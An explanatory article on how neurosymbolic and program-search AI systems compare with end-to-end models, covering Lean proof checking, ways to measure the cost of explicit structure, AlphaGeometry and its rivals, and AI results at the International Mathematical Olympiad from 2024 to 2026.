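# How neurosymbolic and program-search systems have competed with end-to-end AI models since 2024

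## What counts as explicit structure, and how can its cost be measured?

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with symbolic AI, two approaches that developed separately. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are good. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Symbolic AI works with written rules, such as logical formulas, if–then statements and programs. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* recounts that symbolic methods led early on, but neural networks far surpassed them in the early 2010s. Research on combining the two has grown quickly since about 2021. Whether the combination outperforms a network alone depends on the field, the year and, more than one would like, how one counts.

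Explicit structure, in what follows, is any part of an AI system that consists of symbols with fixed rules and that one can run and inspect apart from the neural network: a program, a formal proof, a deduction engine. An end-to-end model has no such part at the time of use. It takes in "Is 91 prime?" and puts out "no" from its weights alone. It may produce pages of reasoning first and still be end-to-end, because nothing outside the network runs or checks those pages. d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, draws the border in much the same place. Symbols going in and coming out do not make a language model neurosymbolic, in his view, but a model whose code a computer then executes does qualify. (Researchers disagree about how far the name stretches.)

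A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines a neural network with explicit structure. For example, the chess program Stockfish pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

Program search means generating many candidate programs and keeping those that pass a test, such as reproducing given examples. In one case from *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), a language model received 100 labelled numbers of 100 digits each and had to find the rule behind the labels. It tried rules based on the last digit and the sum of the digits, then remainders, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for recognising primes. Anyone can run the resulting program on other numbers.

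Candidate programs are often written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. Regular expressions are a familiar example: the pattern `[0-9]{4}` matches any four digits in a row, but no regular expression can calculate a mortgage payment. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) built a DSL of 91 functions for puzzles on coloured grids, including one that finds the enclosed holes in a shape. A small vocabulary makes programs easier to search through and audit, but it also limits what they can express.

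### What a proof checker does

A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs in a formal language, and a computer checks every step. Lean is the proof assistant that matters most here. This small theorem adapts an example from *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant*, a textbook chapter:

```lean
theorem modus_ponens (P Q : Prop) (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : P) : Q := by
  apply h1
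  exact h2
```

The top line is the statement. P and Q are any two propositions, `h1` is the assumption that P implies Q, `h2` is the assumption that P holds, and the Q after the last colon is what needs proving. Because P implies Q, it is enough to prove P, so the command `apply h1` changes the goal from Q to P. Then `exact h2` supplies the proof of P, which completes the proof.

These commands, called tactics, build a single expression, here `h1 h2`. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that Lean treats a proposition as a type, in the programmer's sense of "integer" or "text", and a proof as an object of that type. So `h1` is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, `h2` is a proof of P, and applying `h1` to `h2` gives a proof of Q. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, works out the type of the finished expression and compares it with the statement. If the last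 line were changed to `exact h1`, Lean would report an error, because `h1` is not a proof of P.

According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". A bug in a tactic can therefore cause a confusing error message, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing independent checkers, explains that a reader can ignore how a proof was found and trust only the checker. This makes it acceptable for a language model to write proofs, even though its output can be fluent but wrong.

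The kernel's guarantee covers only whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean's developers distinguish from what the theorem's statement means. A person or a model must still translate the statement from ordinary language into Lean, a step called formalisation (autoformalisation when a model does it). Mistakes are easy to make here. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a careless translator can end up with a different theorem from the one intended. A proof can also depend on a gap, which Lean marks with the word `sorry`, or on an extra axiom that someone has added; one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a trusted file and that a separate tool confirm that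 the proof establishes exactly that statement.

Two kinds of AI system write Lean proofs. A purpose-built prover is trained or engineered specifically for formal proofs. A general agent is an ordinary language model that works in a loop with tools, including Lean, and has no task-specific training.

### Five places where structure can sit

The best-known classification of hybrid systems, by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, has six types. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) orders them by how tightly the neural and symbolic parts are integrated, from conventional neural networks to a full integration that, according to Kautz, nobody had achieved. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses three types: the network supports the symbolic part, the symbolic part supports the network, or the two form a joint architecture. For questions about cost, it is more useful to classify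 systems by how much of the final answer depends on the explicit structure. The scale below does this, running roughly from least to most, and later sections use it.

1. In training only. Developers use a symbolic system to make examples or score attempts, then deploy the network alone. Lean can generate unlimited correct theorems and proofs as training material, as Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, point out. The finished product is an end-to-end model by the definition above, even though it owes something to symbols.

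2. As a tool the model may call. In Program-Aided Language models, a language model translates a question into Python, Python computes the result, and the model puts the result back into words. A chatbot with a code interpreter has the same arrangement, except that the model can also decide to skip the tool.

3. As a checker that accepts or rejects. The model proposes something formal, say a condition that should hold throughout a program's run, and a separate verifier decides whether it does. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) calls this "generate-and-check" and describes it as the dominant way of using language models in program analysis. Its appeal is that the argument for correctness does not depend on the model at all.

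4. As the form of the output. What the user receives is a program or a proof, and the network can leave the scene. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model writes short, readable decision rules for computer systems ahead of time, so that no neural network runs while the system is working. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) makes the case for data analysis: an analyst can read the code, test it and correct it, and the code gives the same result each time it runs.

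5. As the search that decides the answer. A symbolic procedure works through the possibilities, and the network only suggests where to look. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions, far too many to search, and DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks to pick out the promising moves. The deduction engine in AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry solver, belongs here as well.

A system can have explicit structure in several places. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses Lean in training, to check proofs and as its output language.

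Checkers also differ enormously in strength, which the scale does not show. Lean's kernel establishes that a theorem holds in every case it covers, whereas checking that a program reproduces a few examples is a much weaker test. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues worked with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver uses a few pairs of coloured grids to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. For 106 of 120 puzzles, their system found a program that reproduced all the worked examples, but the system solved at most 68.

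### Why the cost matters

Some researchers want advanced AI to consist of readable programs, because people might be able to verify a program but have little hope of verifying a large neural network. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes this idea furthest. It proposes using neural networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, but deploying only ordinary code that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. The paper calls this approach the only path to guaranteed safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, a claim many in the field would dispute. Even if the claim is right, companies and governments will use systems without such proofs if the provable ones solve half as many problems at ten times the price.

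Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, splits this concern in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls the first half "implementation competitiveness". A hybrid can fail on either count. One that needs three years of specialist work on its formal language may be excellent but arrive too late to compete, while another may be quick to build but handle only the most neatly defined third of its users' problems.

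### Five measures of the cost

The capability cost of explicit structure is the successes, money, time, or range of tasks that developers or users give up by requiring it. No single number measures all of these.

The simplest measure is the difference in success rate with and without explicit structure. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same 120 puzzles under two conditions. The model either predicted the answer grid directly (called transduction in the ARC literature) or wrote a program in the DSL that states the rule (induction). Direct prediction solved 93 puzzles and the best program-writing method solved 68, a difference of 25 puzzles, or about 21 percentage points. However, seven puzzles were solved only by a method that wrote programs in the DSL.

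Systems with similar success rates can use different amounts of money or compute per solved task, so that figure needs its own column. With one attempt per grid, direct prediction used 1.39 model calls per puzzle and scored 63.8 out of 120 under the benchmark's usual part-mark scoring. Sampling programs took 9.9 calls per puzzle to reach a similar score, and combining sampled programs with an evolutionary search took 5.2. That is roughly 2.6 calls per solved puzzle for direct prediction, 18 for sampling and 10 for the search. The last two figures already include a saving from stopping early once the programs fit all the examples, which direct prediction can't do. Structure can also reduce the training data needed. In the article that Scientific American reprinted from Nature, Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who works on robot training, says that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples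 to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99% accuracy, and that adding a symbolic reasoner cuts this to a tenth.

Coverage is the share of tasks in a field that a system's formal language can express. It is easy to overlook because results tables tend to omit tasks outside the language. *Agentic Interpretation* gives examples from software security: whether an outside component is safe to use, or whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects the version in use. Analysts need answers to such questions, but often no verifier exists to check them.

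Specifying the task also takes human work. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) identifies writing rules by hand for every new task as a bottleneck. The extreme case is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense down as logic, and which now holds more than 25 million axioms. Language models have begun to take over some of this work. For the ARC puzzles, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues first designed two vocabularies themselves, but neither could express enough of the 1,000 training puzzles. They then had one model extract the recurring concepts from those puzzles and used another to help build the final DSL in six stages. This took much less work than Cyc, but it was still a substantial effort, and the resulting language covers only one kind of puzzle.

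The last measure is lag, the number of months between the best end-to-end model reaching a given score and a hybrid reaching it. If an end-to-end model reaches 60% in March and a hybrid does so in September, the lag is six months. If the hybrid gets there first, the lag is negative. Lag remains informative when scores approach a benchmark's maximum, because two systems can have the same 98% success rate even if one reached it a year later. Lag and human work relate mostly to Hubinger's training competitiveness, while success rate and coverage relate mostly to performance competitiveness.

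A hybrid's overall success rate is its coverage, the share of tasks its formal language can state, multiplied by its solve rate on those tasks. In a hypothetical field where the language can state 70% of the tasks and the hybrid solves 90% of those, it solves 63% overall (0.70 × 0.90), less than an end-to-end model that solves 75%.

| Coverage | Solve rate on covered tasks | Share of all tasks solved | Against the end-to-end model's 75% |
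|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 63% | 12 points behind |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 5 points behind |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 10.5 points ahead |

Even with a perfect solver, this hybrid would trail its rival, because its language covers only 70% of the tasks. A wider language would close the gap, with the two systems tying at about 83% coverage. The bottom row assumes that newly covered tasks are as easy as the old ones, which is generous because people tend to formalise the convenient part of a field first. If the hybrid solved only 40% of the tasks that the wider language added, it would score 73% overall and still trail.

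One shortcut is to pass the uncovered 30% of tasks to the end-to-end model. If that model solves three quarters of them, the combined system also reaches 85.5%. But more than a quarter of the correct answers then come without a program or proof, so anyone who wanted explicit structure for safety doesn't have it for those tasks.

### What can spoil a comparison

Very few published comparisons hold everything else equal. The cleanest design is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure what changes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues come close to this by keeping the model fixed, but their study still has most of the usual problems.

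The systems being compared often get unequal amounts of compute. In one study, direct prediction got 16.7 model calls per puzzle at its largest setting, while the program-writing methods could use at most 16 and often used far fewer. The researchers acknowledge that this puts the program-writing methods at a disadvantage. Other studies favor the hybrid system by allowing it thousands of attempts and the model it is compared with only one.

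Using different base models distorts a comparison more. A hybrid takes time to build, so it often uses an older network than the end-to-end model it competes with. The harness, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools, can differ too. Even when the method is fixed, the choice of model affects the result. When the ARC researchers repeated their experiment with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, direct prediction's lead grew to more than 30 puzzles at every budget. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a cost measured on one model does not always carry over to the next. The puzzles are also public, and the study cannot rule out that either model was trained on some of them.

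The choice of benchmark can also bias the comparison, because researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and those tasks suit explicit structure. In the invented example, the hybrid would score 90% on a benchmark made only of tasks that its language can state. If the end-to-end model scored 75% on the same benchmark, the hybrid would appear 15 points ahead, although it is 12 points behind across the whole field. However, Belova and colleagues argue that language models, too, reason in depth only where rigorous abstractions already exist, as in mathematics and programming. If they are right, checkable benchmarks overstate the ability of both kinds of system, by unknown amounts.

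Finally, most scores come from the people who built the system, and they choose which runs, settings and rivals to report. Three of the four researchers behind the ARC study work only at Gibran.AI, the fourth works there part-time, and the evolutionary search is their own method. Their main result, a loss of 25 puzzles, goes against them, which makes them more credible. A developer's claim of victory deserves more caution until someone else has rerun the test.

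## Do geometry solvers with symbolic engines still lead?

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, proves theorems in plane geometry with a symbolic engine and a small language model. Other researchers have since rerun parts of it, replaced its neural network and found a mistake in one of its proofs. This makes geometry a good field for examining which component was responsible for the result.

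### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

In the system described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the symbolic engine runs first. It takes the premises of a problem and applies a fixed list of geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". It stores every new fact in a deductive database and applies the rules again. A second component uses algebraic rules to treat relations between angles, ratios and distances as linear equations. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it deduces b = d, because both are halfway between a and c. The two components exchange facts until neither can add any, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes.

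The engine only works with points already in the diagram, so if it still hasn't proved the goal, running it for longer won't help. The language model then proposes a new point, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. This loop repeats up to 16 times.

In a simple case, the task is to prove that if triangle ABC has AB = AC, then the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC and runs out of new facts without reaching the goal.
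2. The language model proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has BD = DC, and it also has B, D and C on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and AD, which they share). They are therefore congruent, and angle ABD equals angle ACD.
5. Since D lies on BC, these are the triangle's angles at B and C, which completes the proof.

D is an auxiliary point, which isn't in the problem statement but is needed for the proof. There are infinitely many points one could add, and earlier programs used hand-written templates to choose among them.

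Few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh and colleagues made their own training data. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of premises, ran the symbolic engine on each, and traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed. Some proofs used a point that was not needed to state the conclusion, and these served as examples of useful auxiliary points. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which contained auxiliary points. The network trained on them has only 151 million parameters. The symbolic engine is therefore used both to produce the training data and to derive the proofs.

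### What the network added

The test set is 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students, which the researchers translated into the engine's language. AlphaGeometry solved 25. The symbolic engine alone solved 14, so the network's auxiliary points accounted for the other 11. The same engine solved 15 when GPT-4 suggested the points instead, and 18 with hand-written rules. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs in English without the engine.

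Other ablations reduced the network's training or the search. Without pretraining on the full set of synthetic proofs, the system solved 21 problems, which suggests that a network proposes better points once it has learned what the engine can derive unaided. Without the later fine-tuning on proofs with auxiliary points, it solved 23. It also solved 21 with a fifth of the training data, and the same number when the search kept 8 candidate sequences of constructions at a time instead of 512. On a mostly easier set of 231 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, against 92.2% for the engine with hand-written rules.

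These figures suggest that hard problems require the neural network, but that conclusion depends on which non-neural solvers were tested, and later work produced much stronger ones.

### Better rivals without a network

Wu's method, which Wen-Tsün Wu published in the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points. It then checks algebraically whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 15 in a new test, even though the software used could not express four of the 30. Fourteen of the 15 took under five seconds each on a laptop.

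Wu's algebraic method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 21 problems between them, with no neural network. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry solved 27 between them, because Wu's method solved two of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. For comparison, the average gold medallist's score is equivalent to 25.9 problems. But Wu's method doesn't produce a proof that people can readily follow.

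In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (December 2025) tested the network's contribution more directly. Their system, HAGeo, keeps the loop but replaces the language model with simple rules. It calculates coordinates for the whole diagram and looks for points with special properties, such as a midpoint that lies on an existing circle. It picks among these candidates at random, adds points over six rounds, and runs the engine. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems on a 64-core machine without a graphics processor.

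Even more surprisingly, Duan and colleagues' random baseline, which adds auxiliary points with no preference for convenient ones, solved 25 problems, matching AlphaGeometry's published score. They credit AlphaGeometry with only 24, because its proof of a 2020 problem assumes without proof that three points lie on a line.

| Method | Neural network? | Solved out of 30 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Yes | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
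| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Engine with hand-written rules | No | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine plus Wu's method | No | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 (24 after correction) | Trinh and colleagues |
| HAGeo's engine with random points | No | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry plus Wu's method | Yes | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
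| HAGeo | No | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

This comparison changes more than one component, however. HAGeo's engine runs about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and, unlike AlphaGeometry's, can treat two differently named points as the same point, so some of the random baseline's performance must come from the engine. Running AlphaGeometry's network on HAGeo's engine would settle the matter, but Duan and colleagues do not report that experiment.

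The HAGeo researchers built a larger test of 409 problems with difficulty ratings. Adding random points to the diagrams solved 204, and choosing points by HAGeo's rules solved 263, with the same engine and 2,048 attempts per problem. Choosing points well therefore matters a great deal, but simple rules can do it. AlphaGeometry solved 177, although the researchers had to shrink its search drastically to fit their machine. All the methods struggled with the hardest problems. Of the 65 hardest, HAGeo solved nine even with 8,192 attempts per problem, and AlphaGeometry solved two.

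At least on the 30-problem set, most of the performance seems to come from a fast engine that can test thousands of constructions. A neural proposer is one of several ways to supply them.

### Where the next gains came from

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to AlphaGeometry that improves every part of the system. Its formal language can now express questions such as "find the angle", linear equations between lengths or angles, problems about moving points, and points that must satisfy three or more conditions. These additions raised the share of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 that the language can express from 66% to 88%. It still excludes solid geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations and problems with an arbitrary number of points.

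AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems (84%), up from 27 (54%) for its predecessor. Its wider language could express 44 of the problems, up from 33. If it had solved only the same share of expressible problems as its predecessor (27 of 33), it would have solved 36. By this rough estimate, nine of the 15 extra problems were solved because of the wider language and six because of better solving. The estimate assumes that the newly expressible problems are no harder than the old ones.

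The engine also became over 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it cannot solve without auxiliary points, it took an average of 3.4 seconds to make every deduction it could, down from about 1,180. Like HAGeo's, the new engine accepts two names for one point, which allows proofs that are often much easier than direct ones. Suppose that lines a and b meet at X, and the task is to show that X lies on a circle. The language model can introduce X′, where line a meets the circle, and the engine can try to prove that X′ lies on b. If it succeeds, X and X′ are the same point, so X lies on the circle.

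AlphaGeometry 2 runs several search trees in parallel. According to The Decoder's *AlphaGeometry2*, the trees use different strategies for adding constructions, and each can use facts established by the others. The system was part of Google DeepMind's silver-medal entry at the 2024 Olympiad.

The team also translated the training data from the formal language into natural language and trained another model on it. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (Bordg, 2026) reports that this model and the one trained on the formal language performed identically on the IMO problems. Bordg finds this unsurprising, because the formal language expresses the same geometric statements in a different notation. So the engine needs the formal language, but the network doesn't seem to learn any better from it. The Decoder adds that the models could write full proofs, not just propose points, and takes this as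 a sign that future models might work without an engine. However, writing some full proofs is a much weaker result than solving 42 of 50 problems.

Other groups have reached similar scores with their own engines. TongGeometry combines neural models with a guided tree search. Duan and colleagues credit both it and AlphaGeometry 2 with solving all 30 problems in the original set, but note that TongGeometry's technical details remain unavailable. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents InternGeometry, a language-model agent that solved 44 of the 50 problems. The problem-by-problem comparison with ByteDance's solver, Seed-Geometry, implies that Seed-Geometry solved 43.

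InternGeometry used only 13,000 training examples, 0.004% as many as AlphaGeometry 2. Most of the six problems it failed to solve require calculations that current geometry engines cannot express. At this level, the range of problems the engines can express limits the score more than the ability to find proofs does.

### Is a special engine still needed?

The best argument against a special geometry engine comes from AxiomProver, an AI prover that writes its proofs in Lean and has no such engine. It attempted the 2025 Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. In one problem, every point of the plane is coloured red or green, and whenever three points of the same colour form a triangle, the centre of the circle through them also has that colour. The task is to prove that the whole plane is one colour. Axiom writes in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that it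 had thought such a problem might require a full geometry engine. AxiomProver solved it without one, and Axiom concluded that an engine "Is Not A Must-Have".

That is only one problem, and Axiom still expects a randomly chosen geometry problem to be hard to formalise. AxiomProver also relies on Lean, so its success shows that a general proof language can sometimes replace a specialised one, but not that a model can do without explicit structure.

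GPT-4's score of zero out of 30 is weak evidence about end-to-end models two years newer. Axiom notes that the one problem AI left unsolved at the 2025 Olympiad was in combinatorics, so at least some AI system could solve that year's geometry problem. HAGeo solved it in under 20 seconds, but one problem a year is too few to rank systems. The scores of 42, 43 and 44 out of 50 all belong to systems with symbolic engines, and we can't infer from them how a current general model would do on the same problems in plain English. Systems with engines have a strong record on this benchmark, but a direct comparison is needed to establish whether they lead today's end-to-end models.

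A geometry engine also gives a weaker guarantee than one might expect from a proof system. Bordg points out that AlphaGeometry's engine has no formal proof of soundness, that is, no proof that its rules can never derive a false statement from true ones. *Euclean* (2026) adds that the engine reads the orientation of points from a numerically generated diagram, so a proof's correctness may depend on how the program drew the diagram. The faulty 2020 proof shows that the concern is real.

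Lean would be a more trustworthy checker, but geometry is awkward to state in it. Human readers assume that the three points of "triangle ABC" don't lie on one line, but Lean's standard mathematical library, Mathlib, requires that assumption to be stated. LeanGeo, an earlier project, avoids some of this work by adding its own axioms and sending facts that look obvious in a diagram to an outside solver. *Euclean* stays within Mathlib and uses a language model to supply the missing conditions. Its pipeline produced 177,597 formal problems, compared with roughly 200 in LeanGeo.

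Many of the translations are wrong. When experts checked translations of 180 harder competition problems, they accepted the first attempt for 48.9% of the problems and at least one of five attempts for 73.3%. Goedel v2, an open prover, proved 13.6% of the large collection, or 15.1% after training on that collection. A stronger prover, Aristotle, proved 25 problems in a sample of 100 and left 19 undecided, which implies that the other 56 were false, trivial or otherwise defective. Low scores on these problems therefore reflect bad translations as well as weak provers.

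Specialised engines also need problems translated into their own language, and language models often get this wrong. *NL2AGBench* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on translating 48 English problems into AlphaGeometry's language. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 75%, Gemini 3.1 on 62.5%, and Qwen3 235B, the best open model, on 12.5%. With 54 worked examples in the prompt, Gemini rose to 83.3%, GPT-5.4 to 79.2% and Qwen3 to 45.8%. These gains suggest that many failures come from unfamiliar syntax, which newer models may well overcome.

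Even these scores are probably generous, because the researchers excluded problems that took AlphaGeometry too long and counted a translation as correct if it ran without error. A mistranslation that happens to state a different true theorem could pass this test. The test does catch some mistakes, as when a model described a triangle with its right angle at A but asked for a proof that the right angle was at B, which left AlphaGeometry running without result.

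AlphaGeometry 2 would solve far fewer problems if it relied on automatic translation. Chervonyi and colleagues used Gemini to translate the 44 problems that the system's language could express, and it succeeded on 33. If the solver then proved its usual share of those, the automatic system would solve about 31 or 32 of the 50 problems, roughly 63%, instead of the 84% it reaches with human help. Better translators would narrow that gap, but an end-to-end model that reads the problems in English doesn't need translation.

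## How do formal and natural-language systems compare at the Mathematical Olympiad?

Only one or two of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are geometry, and the rest are algebra, combinatorics and number theory. Contestants write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, and each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. AI developers have attempted the contest in each of the past three years, some with Lean and others in ordinary language. This comes close to a controlled comparison of the two approaches, although the problems change every year and developers can use as much computing power as they like.

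### How AlphaProof worked in 2024

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. A position is the set of goals left to prove, a move is a Lean tactic, and a win is a finished proof that Lean accepts.

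Learning this way takes an enormous number of games, and people have written few theorems in Lean. The team therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A Nature Asia press release (2025) puts the training set at 80 million formal statements, which would mean dozens of Lean versions of each problem if both figures describe the same collection. A mistranslated problem is still useful for training because it is still a mathematical statement, which AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

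*AlphaProof Paper*, a set of notes on a blog post by team member Julian Schrittwieser, describes how AlphaProof's search differs from a board-game search. One example theorem is that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9).

1. The search starts from the theorem itself.
2. The network suggests several tactics. One of them, induction, replaces the theorem with two smaller goals: the case n = 0, and the step from any n to n + 1.
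3. The search tries further tactics on each goal and spends most of its effort on the promising branches.
4. A chess player needs only one good move, but a proof by induction needs both goals. The search therefore scores this branch by the harder of the two.
5. Once Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest similar steps in future.

Many Olympiad problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 in 2024 asked for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers. A natural guess, all integers, fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The credits in Google DeepMind's announcement also list informal systems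 for finding final answers, so the entry did not rely on Lean alone.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the contest. *DeepMind's latest*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, calls this test-time reinforcement learning. The system generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it found a full solution. For Problem 1, an easier variation might consider only whole-number values of α.

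People translated the six contest problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four complete solutions earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, graded the proofs under the contest's rules.

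One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days. Eric Wieser (2024) announced the result on the Lean community's forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. In response, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system could claim a silver medal after three days on one problem, and pointed out that the students would also have solved far more with that much time.

### Natural language takes the lead in 2025

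A year later, two systems that worked entirely in natural language, an advanced version of Google's Gemini with Deep Think and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI, each scored 35 points, the gold-medal cutoff. They solved the same five problems. According to the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's model read the official problem statements and worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Willison judged Google's result much more impressive than its 2024 one because a single model finished in the allotted time and nobody had to translate the problems first.

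Both models were end-to-end during the contest, but The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* notes that the companies may have used symbolic verifiers during training.

Formal systems solved almost as many problems as natural-language systems in 2025. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes how Harmonic, a start-up, posted Lean proofs of five problems by its system Aristotle. ByteDance reported that Seed-Prover, which also writes Lean proofs, spent three days on the contest and earned a silver medal with 30 points, for four complete solutions and part of a fifth. It finished the fifth after the contest. Natural-language systems therefore had a greater advantage in speed and in not needing a translator than in the number of problems solved.

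The IMO's own graders, called coordinators, marked Google's proofs, but three former medallists marked OpenAI's, according to Scientific American. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* relays a report that OpenAI had not entered. Evan Chen (2025), a coordinator in both years, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the marking scheme for students exists before the exam and that the leaders of each national team also see their students' solutions. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, another coordinator recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking for marks on the spot. The IMO's president said that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, their computing power or whether people had helped.

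Lean can check a formal proof without a coordinator, but formal entries are difficult to compare if each developer writes its own version of the problems. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published unofficial Lean versions and argued that developers who failed to agree on a common version deserved criticism for evading comparison. Differences between versions matter because all five non-geometry problems that year asked contestants to determine an answer, and a Lean statement that already contained the answer would leave the prover with only the proof to find. When Harmonic announced its result, Myers asked why it had prepared its own statements.

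Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Some of the rise from 28 to 35 may therefore reflect an easier set of problems.

### Perfect scores in 2026, with some caveats

In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, Huawei for its Celia system and Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote) for its dots-note-3.0 model. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished, with a time limit for submitting solutions. Xiaohongshu said that it allowed no human intervention and that it sent its solutions to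 the organisers for grading.

Official graders did score AI entries that year. NVIDIA's system also took part, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. The evidence for the two perfect scores, however, comes mainly from the companies' own announcements. The Romanian news outlet Jurnalul (2026) writes that the organisers graded both entries, but its article misdates AlphaProof's silver medal by a year, so it adds little support.

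It is also unclear how much explicit structure the two systems used. Xiaohongshu presents dots-note-3.0 as a large language model, and Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that it is the lightest of three related models. This suggests that it worked in natural language but does not rule out tools. Huawei's entry looks more like a general agent. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a thinly sourced account that uses Celia's Chinese name, describes an agent system built on the openPangu 2.0 Pro model and mentions "tool collaboration". It is not established whether the tools included Lean.

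| Year | System | Working language | Score out of 42 | Time | Hand-formalised problems? | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 | Minutes to three days per problem | Yes | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Natural | 35 | Contest time | No | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Natural | 35 | Contest time | No | Three former medallists |
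| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Formal | 30 | Three days | Unclear | IMO, according to ByteDance |
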